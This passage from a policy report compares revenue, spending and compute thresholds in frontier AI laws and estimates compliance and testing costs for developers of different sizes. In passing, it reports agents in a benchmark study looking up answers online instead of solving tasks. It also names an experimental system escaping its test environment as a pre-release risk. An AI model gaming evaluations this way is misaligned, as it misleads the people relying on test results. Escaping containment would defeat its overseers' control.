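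"Very large frontier developers" have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which judges whether their safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months. Each tier has the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power applies to frontier developers of any size. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

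The 36-month window makes the large tier easier to enter than it first appears, because a company needs to average only about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending. By contrast, the June draft applied to companies with $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

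Two hypothetical companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. One earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. The other earns $30 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion. The June draft would have put only the first company in the heavier category, whereas the July bill would put only the second there. Switching from revenue to spending is sensible if spending is a better guide to a model's danger, but it moves the duty to test towards young companies that rely on investors' money.

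The deadlines also favour companies that are already large, which would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. A company that became large in 2030 would have 90 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, while a newcomer might have to write its first one in those 90 days. Giving every company a year from the date it qualifies could fix this without weakening any of the tests.

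The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only a new act of Congress could extend the duties to smaller companies. Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years, considering inflation, the cost of training and advances in efficiency.

### Where the federal bill stands

The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, 2026, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the wider package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

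On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. She had not released the full text of the new version by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues list no changes to the tiers, but the thresholds remain uncertain without the text. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to introduce it again.

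Floor preemption could matter for small developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), one question for a December panel was who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state that required audits from companies with $100 million in revenue could argue that its law was more protective of the public because it reached more developers. The July bill would have blocked such a law, but Trahan's version might not.

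### Four developers under the laws

Consider four imaginary developers:

- A university group trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights free of charge.
- A start-up has spent $300 million on AI over three years and earned $40 million. Its largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations.
- An open-weight lab earns $200 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion over three years. Its largest model took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million in compute.
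- A leading lab earns $20 billion a year, has spent $30 billion over three years and has trained a model with 10^27 operations.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 1047 and RAISE as passed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Light general-purpose duties | None | None | None |
| Start-up | Systemic-risk duties | None | None | None |
| Open-weight lab | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties | Transparency and incident reports | Large tier: framework, yearly audit, registration |
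| Leading lab | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties | Full duties | Very large tier: also independent verification |

The laws place few burdens on the university group. The EU's rules exempt models built only for research, though publishing a model's weights may bring it back within the Act. Free and open models are also exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, so the group would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

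No American law or bill in the table covers the start-up, but the EU requires it to evaluate its model for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, just as OpenAI must. The AI Act's compute threshold applies regardless of a provider's revenue. The start-up may try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not present such risks despite the compute, but this takes time and expertise. Critics who say that testing duties reach small companies therefore have a much better case in Europe than in the United States.

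The open-weight lab's obligations depend heavily on which trigger a law uses. California treats it as a minor case because its revenue is below $500 million, while the FRONTIER Act would require it to be audited every year. Reflection AI, an American start-up of roughly this type, raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open-weight models, and a company with that much money could spend more than $1 billion before it had many customers.

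The bill does not forbid the lab from publishing its weights. It lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new transparency report, and its security duties cover only "nonpublic" weights. It also has no general requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. SB 1047 had one, but its final text covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled, not copies other people had downloaded.

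### How many models cross the lines

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed took over 10^25 operations to train. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Far fewer had passed 10^26, but Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of them. Outsiders often have to estimate these figures from a company's chips and training time, because many developers no longer publish them.

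In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). They also expected the number of newly covered models to grow every year.

These forecasts count models, and one company may release several in a year, so they are compatible with the claim that only a few companies face the rules. They also suggest, however, that a fixed compute threshold will gradually cover more developers, including some well behind the leaders. A training run of 10^26 operations was close to the largest in the world when California's legislators debated SB 1047, but by 2028 it may be ordinary for a second-tier company.

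Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Under this threshold, the median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. A moving threshold would keep the rule focused on the leading developers, but a developer could not be sure of its duties in advance because they would depend on how much compute others had used.

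### Why compute thresholds drift or miss

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Regulators can also measure compute before a model is finished, and developers know roughly how much they plan to use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore recommended that regulators use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what the developer has to do next. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replied that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

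The link between compute and capability weakens as training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 10^25 operations in a little over two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. Epoch put the training compute of its V3 model at about 3 × 10^24 operations, below even the European threshold, and the R1 model built on V3 matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment notes that compute thresholds risk missing smaller models with worrying capabilities and covering work that is no longer at the frontier.

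Developers have also changed how they use compute. After the main training run, they improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks successfully. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count this compute but not inference, the compute a model uses to answer a question. A model that can spend an hour on a cyberattack is more dangerous than the same model with a one-minute limit, although its training compute is identical. In 2025 Epoch estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a company's best model is not always the one trained with the most compute.

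Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, creates another gap because the small model acquires much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. The legislature tried to close this gap in the version of RAISE it passed, which covered a distilled model if its parent was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The EU counts the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. A distillation rule can quickly reach small companies, since many start-ups can afford $5 million.

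A small company could take on duties by modifying another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Almost no small firm would use that much on a large model. SB 1047 set its threshold for modifications at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

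The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It adds the compute for the "original training run" to that for any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $50,000 fine-tuning it. The bill could mean that the start-up has trained a frontier model and owes a transparency report, or that only the company that did the original training counts. The second reading fits the sponsors' stated aim better, and the Commerce Department could confirm it, but a clear sentence in the bill would help small companies.

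Without a rule on affiliates, a large company such as Google could look small by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no revenue of its own. The FRONTIER Act counts an affiliate's revenue and spending, but defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which the drafters surely did not intend. The Act also does not define "control", so it is unclear whether a cloud company's minority stake in a start-up would push the start-up into a higher tier.

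AI laws may be hard to enforce against the foreign developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and the EU AI Act to any provider that places a model on the European market. A Chinese lab that publishes weights and has no American office would be hard to fine, yet its open model could compete with one from an American lab that pays for a yearly audit. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this problem but create another for small firms. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a European company that builds the model into its product may count as the provider and take on the provider's duties.

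### The case for regulating the company

Many of these problems come from judging one model at a time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, proposed regulating the developer instead. They suggested a trigger based on a company's total spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustration.

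Part of their argument is that some risks arise before a model is released. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months, an employee may steal the weights, or an experimental system may escape its test environment. These risks depend on how the company runs its research and security as a whole, and a duty attached to each model's release would come too late to address them. A company is also easier to identify than a dangerous model, and its total budget does not fall below the threshold just because one training run becomes cheaper.

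A spending threshold also suits opponents of heavy regulation. A line of $1 billion exempts university groups and most start-ups however efficient their models become, and a new technique would not unexpectedly bring them under the law. The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide which companies it covers and spending to decide how much they have to do.

An entity-based trigger can also miss dangerous models. If a small team built a highly capable cyberattack model for $20 million, it would have no duty to test it. The case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is strongest if the worst risks come from the largest laboratories, and it weakens as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build. Revenue is a worse trigger than spending in this respect, because a company with no product can stay below a revenue line for years. Safe Superintelligence's founders said at its launch in 2024 that they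 would release no product before building a safe superintelligence, and the company has since raised billions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so a company below the revenue line would remain in the lowest tier even after spending $5 billion.

### Staying small to avoid a rule

A legal threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Economists have studied this in France, where many labour rules, such as the requirement to set up a works council, begin when a company has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly with size, but France has unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above.

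They compared this pattern with a model in which more productive managers run larger firms, and estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their main estimate, the rules cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, largely because French wages do not fall enough to offset the tax. Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained. The exemption therefore helped small firms against large ones, which is the opposite of what critics predict for AI. But some of the firms that stayed at 49 employees might have grown into serious competitors.

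The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer comparison. It requires public companies to have auditors examine their financial controls, but regulators repeatedly postponed that duty for companies whose outside investors held less than $75 million in shares. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that some companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outside investors.

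AI companies would probably respond differently to each type of threshold. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it by a tenth, lose very little performance and avoid the FRONTIER Act. It could spend the savings on inference, which does not count towards the compute threshold. Turning away customers to keep revenue under $500 million would be far more expensive. A company that had spent $900 million on AI and expected to spend $5 billion would be very unlikely to stop there to avoid an audit, because most of the audit's cost would not rise with further spending.

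Compute thresholds are therefore the easiest to avoid, and revenue thresholds the hardest. Avoidance would be difficult to detect at present, because estimates of undisclosed training compute are too rough to show whether models cluster just below 10^26. Developers might also be tempted to avoid a spending threshold by splitting into separate legal entities, which the affiliate rule exists to prevent.

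### Are small developers safely exempt?

Supporters of the federal bill say that complaints on behalf of small developers are misplaced. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is convincing for most small firms, because a company that builds medical software on another company's model, or trains a small model for translation, has no obligations under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Neither text gives start-ups reason to expect that they will need a federal licence, although it is uncertain how the rules apply to fine-tuning.

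Critics can answer that exempting every small business does not help OpenAI's serious challengers, which have to train very large models and spend billions, and so must cross the thresholds to enter the market at all. Suppose that a framework, testing and audits cost $10 million a year. For a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's large tier, spending an average of $333 million a year on AI, that is 3 percent of its AI budget. For a lab that spends $10 billion a year, it is 0.1 percent. The challenger's burden is therefore 30 times as large as a share of its AI spending.

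Still, investors who have put $1 billion into a company are unlikely to withdraw over another $10 million. The company may worry more about the 90-day deadline and finding a qualified auditor than about the fee. The very large tier also adds a cost only for the leaders, which narrows the challenger's disadvantage. The objection about mid-size firms is therefore sound in principle, but the effect looks modest unless compliance costs many times more than this example assumes.

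Lawmakers have so far mostly moved toward higher thresholds, though critics also warn that these may fall once the rules exist. California replaced SB 1047, which had no revenue test, with a law that has one, and New York added one to RAISE. Utah's HB 286 would have put its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The main exception is the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold, which comes with a $1 billion spending requirement.

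Some politicians want to regulate AI companies of every size. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring all of them to have a federal charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Her framework does not define an "AI company", and she has not introduced it as a bill. It would also break up the largest firms, so it does not seem intended to protect them, but small developers would need federal approval to operate.

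Because of inflation, the $500 million threshold in SB 53 covers slightly smaller companies every year unless the legislature raises it. The FRONTIER Act would at least require officials to consider inflation. Changes in the technology would put stronger pressure on the thresholds, because the exemptions are based on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive to develop. If a company that had spent $20 million released a model that could help someone attack a hospital network, legislators would have good reason to lower the thresholds, and the laws would then cover many developers that are now exempt.

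## Estimates of what compliance and testing cost

The examples so far have used invented budgets, such as $2 million for a set of evaluations. Researchers and lobbyists made most of the published estimates before the laws were final, and the estimates cover very different companies. Much of the confusion comes from applying a figure for one kind of company to another. The best-known case is the claim that the EU AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of AI.

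### The 17 percent figure

This number comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission paid for while preparing the Act. The study assumes a custom-built AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It lists the tasks an average company would have to do to meet five requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. It takes the time for each task from standard tables that the German government uses, and prices it at €32 an hour. With extra staff and bought-in services, the total is €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

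Testing made up a small part of this cost. The largest item, €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, included €5,000 for outside security testing and a twentieth of a data scientist's time. The Commission meant the requirements for "high-risk" applications, such as software that grades students. The 17 percent figure therefore applies to a fairly cheap business application from a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. It has little bearing on the costs of a frontier developer that has to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

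The method also cannot show whether small companies pay more, because Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs every developer the same percentage of a system's price. They left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants because these vary so much between companies. A representative of a start-up association told them that small companies hire outside lawyers more often, so the omission probably matters most for those companies.

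A report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the figure famous. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* added that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller's report had applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to count as high-risk. CEPS also said the report had ignored work that companies do anyway, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

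These two errors account for most of the total. The study's higher forecast of AI investment in the EU adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion. With both corrections, the study's tables give €2.4 billion for the same five years, or €4.4 billion with the cost of official conformity assessments. Those tables are based on the assumption that 10 percent of systems are high-risk, which is also a guess. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, the German MEP Axel Voss (2022) pointed to the Act's "expansive definition" of high risk and asked the European Parliament for a substitute assessment. CEPS had already accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge the assumption.

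Small firms have a better objection based on the €400,000 figure, which comes from the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. One expert they consulted put the cost lower, at €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation with 100 employees. At the higher estimate, a company with ten products would pay €19,300 to €33,000 per product to set up the system, while a company with a single €170,000 product would pay more for the system than it spent on the product.

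Mueller and the Commission disagreed about whether to count this cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already had such procedures. That is least likely to be true of start-ups, and Renda and colleagues found that small companies were less likely to have a system in place. They thought the expense might deter newcomers from building high-risk systems, but warned against overstating the effect. In the long run, they expected competition among suppliers to lower costs until small and large firms paid nearly the same share.

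A more recent opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, still gives larger figures. It puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers and one high-risk tool, followed by up to €150,000 a year. Its headline also repeats the €31 billion estimate that CEPS had disputed.

### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) looks at companies much more like those that frontier laws cover. The non-profit published it in December, during the final negotiations over the Act, and used the results to argue for stricter rules. The analysis estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding text then under negotiation, which would have required developers to test models with the help of independent experts, write technical documentation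 and set up a quality management system.

For a model trained with 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed that five extra employees would spend three months on internal evaluations. Two would be specialist testers paid about €425,000 a year, the highest salary it had found advertised, and the other three would be paid €200,000. An outside evaluation would require ten expert-days at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000 and help from the developer's own staff. Larger models would need longer internal testing. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, The Future Society assumed that the outside evaluation would last three months and that nine in ten models would fail the first attempt and need a second.

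| Training compute | Total investment | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €0.51 million | €0.16 million | €0.36 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
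| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

This table supports both sides of the dispute. Compliance costs at most 1.34 percent of investment, which would hardly stop anyone from training a model. But investment grows 33-fold from the smallest developer to the largest, while the compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold. The cost is close to fixed, even though The Future Society assumed much harder tests for the largest models. As a share of investment, the smallest developer's cost is therefore 19 times the largest developer's.

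The shares look small partly because The Future Society counted the purchase of a whole computing cluster as investment, with 25,000 chips for GPT-4, on the grounds that cloud companies could rarely rent out enough chips for a frontier model. But a cluster lasts for years and trains many models, and a developer training a model with 10^25 operations can now rent the chips. At the rental prices used earlier in this report, the computing for such a run would cost about $11 million, and the same €0.98 million would be almost a tenth of that. Adding the €41 million a year that The Future Society assumed for staff lowers the share to about 2 percent, but for a start-up with a tenth of that payroll it would be about 7 percent.

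The estimate also assumes that every affected company already has its own testing team, and counts only the additional work. This is reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but a newcomer without such a team would have to build one, and the memo leaves out that expense. It also leaves out the computing used to run the tests, the cost of fixing a model that fails, and any income lost while the model's release is delayed. However, the memo uses San Francisco salaries, which it puts at two to three times European ones, and this pushes the estimate up.

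Negotiators later replaced Article 28b, so the memo estimates the cost of a provision that never took effect. The final Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, so the duty to evaluate does not normally apply to the models in the top row, which have the highest share. The memo's method is still useful because readers can change any assumption they doubt and see how the result changes.

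### Hours of paperwork

In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies with very large AI models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. It proposed the rule under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

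Trade groups thought the estimate was far too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, and asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports, and SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, also objected to the quarterly schedule. These groups represent companies that would have had to do the paperwork, so their complaints are better evidence of what companies disliked than of what the rule would have cost.

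In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours of compliance work in the first year. ChatGPT's answer was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates were probably too low, but for this rule one answer is below the official figure and another is only 14 percent above it. The chatbots had no records of real companies' work, and their answers varied fourfold, so there is little reason to prefer them to the bureau's estimate.

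Either estimate amounts to a small sum for this kind of company. Rinehart notes that the bureau did not convert its hours into dollars, but elsewhere in his article he uses an official wage of about $101 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,140 hours about $115,000. The highest figure he quotes, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, comes from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. At the same wage, that would be 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, more than the bureau expected for all 15 companies together.

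Rinehart gives other reasons to distrust any such number. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found that 76 did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, they do not particularly support a trade group's confidence that the true figure must be higher.

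Rinehart's most useful evidence about small firms concerns a California privacy rule. Economists working for the state estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They assumed that employees would do the work. Rinehart pointed out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, and would pay $17,760 for the same 120 hours, more than two and a half times as much.

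The bureau's 333 hours would have covered only answering a survey. A duty to test adds the cost of running the tests, so these estimates are a lower bound on what an evaluation mandate might cost.

### What companies report

Renda and colleagues analysed 408 position papers that organisations had sent to the Commission before it proposed the Act. About 84 percent expressed no concern about cost. At least 11 percent mentioned compliance costs, and at least 7 percent mentioned administrative burdens. This is weak evidence that cost was a minor worry, because the organisations had only seen a general plan and small companies were less likely than large ones to comment on the detailed requirements.

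*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports from interviews that companies working with high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed for compliance, particularly when they built on open-source models. Cost models miss this problem. A company that buys access to a model can ask its supplier for documents, but the publisher of a free model may have no contract with the people who download it and no staff to answer their questions. The downstream company then has to redo the work or choose a commercial supplier.

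Uncertainty about a rule can also make it more expensive to comply with. In its 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission reported delays in setting up national authorities and in producing standards, guidance and compliance tools, and said these could significantly increase compliance costs. A company that has to guess what will satisfy the regulator may pay for unnecessary tests or pay for the same work twice, and guessing is easier for companies with large legal departments.

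Survey estimates of compliance costs can vary widely, as they do for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In one 2019 survey that Renda and colleagues list, 51 percent of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 and 18 percent had spent more. In another, from the privacy software company DataGrail, 74 percent of small and medium-sized firms had spent over $100,000. A survey around Dublin found that nine in ten had spent €5,000. The surveys may have covered different kinds of firms, and the firms may have counted different things as GDPR spending. Surveys of AI companies will have the same weakness unless they ask for invoices and staff hours.

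### The price of running tests

The cost of the computing needed to run a test is easier to estimate, because researchers have begun to publish what they spend. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. The models worked as agents, using tools such as web browsers to complete tasks in several steps. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or roughly $4,400 per model.

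Costs vary widely around the averages. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the company's site, a run through GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and reasoning, could cost from $7.80 to $2,829. More expensive runs were not always more accurate. One agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5 percent of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6 percent. The price depends on the model, the software that directs it and how long it is allowed to work.

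A single run is also poor evidence, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. The article cites an agent whose score fell from 60 percent on one attempt to 25 percent when it had to succeed consistently over eight. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers can cut conventional question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they have cut the cost of agent benchmarks only by a factor of two to three and a half.

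These nine benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, and none is a dangerous capability evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues left cybersecurity for later work. The nearest equivalents with published prices measure whether a model can do AI research. Hugging Face estimates that one run of PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also made a version that costs less than half as much because many groups could not afford the original.

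A developer may pay less than these figures suggest because it can run its own model without paying the retail price, which independent testers usually pay in full. Testing also requires people to read the records of the runs and spot problems, although Kapoor and colleagues used language models for part of that work. They had to drop one agent from their results after finding a data leak, having already paid for its runs, and they found other agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks.

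*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the cost of running models on three benchmarks changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the amount of text each model read and wrote by the model's price at the time. The cost of testing the best available model rose three- to 18-fold a year, mainly because newer models do much more work on each question. But the cost of reaching any given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

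These two trends affect leaders and followers differently. If the cost of a $2,829 test followed the first trend, it would reach between $25,000 and $917,000 after two years. A developer whose model only matched the earlier model's performance would pay between $28 and $113. The follower's computing bill for tests could therefore fall while the leading lab's rose, the opposite of what critics of mandates expect. The projections are fragile, though, because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. Across all the models they studied, average testing costs stayed level or rose.

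In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. He did not break the figure down, and it is unclear whether he meant the cost to one developer or to everyone who tests models.

### People, audits and delay

A dangerous capability evaluation also needs specialist staff, who probably cost more than the computing. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, two outside specialists working for a month, or about 40 days between them, would cost roughly $120,000. That is three times the computing bill for the entire agent leaderboard.

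Trials with human participants cost even more. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, compares models with people on AI research tasks that allow up to eight hours each. Hugging Face reports that experts made 71 attempts at these tasks. If every attempt had taken a full day at $3,000, the human comparison would have cost $213,000, whereas one pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computing. METR can reuse the human results to judge many models, but a trial that measures whether a model helps novices do something dangerous needs new participants whenever the model changes enough to make the old result doubtful.

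Prices for audits come mainly from other industries. The Future Society found costs of €4,500 for checking low-voltage equipment, €8,500 for approving a type of car, and €50,000 for the riskiest medical devices. Renda and colleagues estimated €16,800 to €23,000 for certifying one €170,000 AI system. Each of these assessments covers one product and follows established procedures. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would examine a whole company every year against a framework the company wrote itself, so at least the early audits would probably cost much more.

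Delay could cost more than testing and other compliance work. The American AI Security Act would let the National Security Agency hold a model for up to 60 days. A company that spends $100 million a year spends about $16 million in that time, eight times a $2 million testing budget. Its staff would presumably do other work, so the loss would be smaller. If the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the market price of the model's capabilities would also drop by 23 to 32 percent in 60 days.

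Any company would suffer this loss, but a large lab has other models on sale while it waits. A start-up may have nothing else to sell and may need the release to raise its next funding round. This cost does not arise in the same way under SB 53 or RAISE, which leave the release date to the developer. A developer can also run many tests during training, in which case evaluation adds little or no delay.

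### One budget at four sizes

Suppose a developer releases one model a year and spends $2 million testing it and documenting the results. The $2 million is the sum of The Future Society's highest figure, about $1.5 million, and the $320,000 for eight runs of the agent leaderboard, rounded up.

| Developer's total yearly spending | Share taken by an assumed $2 million testing budget |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
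| $100 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

A $10 million testing budget would multiply every share by five, leaving the smallest developer no money to train a model. A small developer might manage with less, because a weaker model needs fewer tests and may fail the easy ones early. The Future Society's lowest estimate, about $0.9 million, would still be 9 percent of the smallest developer's spending.

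The assumed budget equals 0.6 percent of the average of $333 million a year for a company just inside the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Companies in the first two rows of the table would fall below that tier, but in Europe a company between those two rows could owe the full duty to evaluate.

### Are the costs trivial beside training?

Supporters of mandates have a good argument about the leading labs and their well-funded challengers, since even $10 million a year in compliance and testing costs is unlikely to deter investors who have already committed $1 billion.

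The argument is weaker for developers who never paid for the training. Many small companies and volunteers download an open-weight model and adapt it to a particular use. For a developer that spends $50,000 on this, one pass through the nine benchmarks at the leaderboard's average price would cost about $4,400, and eight passes would cost $35,600, or 71 percent of the development budget. A developer that gives the adapted model away has no customers over whom to spread the cost.

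Open-source projects also fit poorly into rules written for companies. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the reporting duty could burden them disproportionately, because they "do not easily conform to traditional models of ownership and possession". Even if the work were free, a project with contributors in several countries might have nobody who could sign a report or hire an auditor.

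This objection is right about the cost but usually wrong about the law. The EU's guidelines leave out almost everyone who adapts a model. Even if the FRONTIER Act's unclear wording on fine-tuning did cover the $50,000 developer, it would require reports, not the expensive tests. The published numbers are therefore a reason to keep and clarify the exemptions for most small and open developers, but a poor reason to drop the duty for companies that spend billions.

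The comparison weakens as training gets cheaper. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as one estimate described earlier suggests, matching the performance of an $11 million run would cost about $1.4 million two years later. The salaries of five testers would stay the same, so lawmakers who lowered a threshold to cover such a model would impose the testing cost on developers with much smaller budgets.

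### Where the figures run out

The compliance estimates from The Future Society, Renda and colleagues, the Commerce Department and Rinehart's chatbots are all forecasts of what companies would have to do, and none was checked against a company's accounts afterwards. None includes the cost of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, the audits in Illinois or the outside evaluations in the EU's Code of Practice. Only The Future Society's memo covers evaluations of general-purpose models in any detail, and it predates all three.

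SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the companies it covers now know roughly what it has cost them. A useful disclosure would separate the tests they added because of the law from those they already ran, and would give the length of any release delay. Figures from a company that has just crossed a threshold would be the most informative, since the leading labs had safety teams and published frameworks before the law required them.

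## Entry and concentration after earlier regulations

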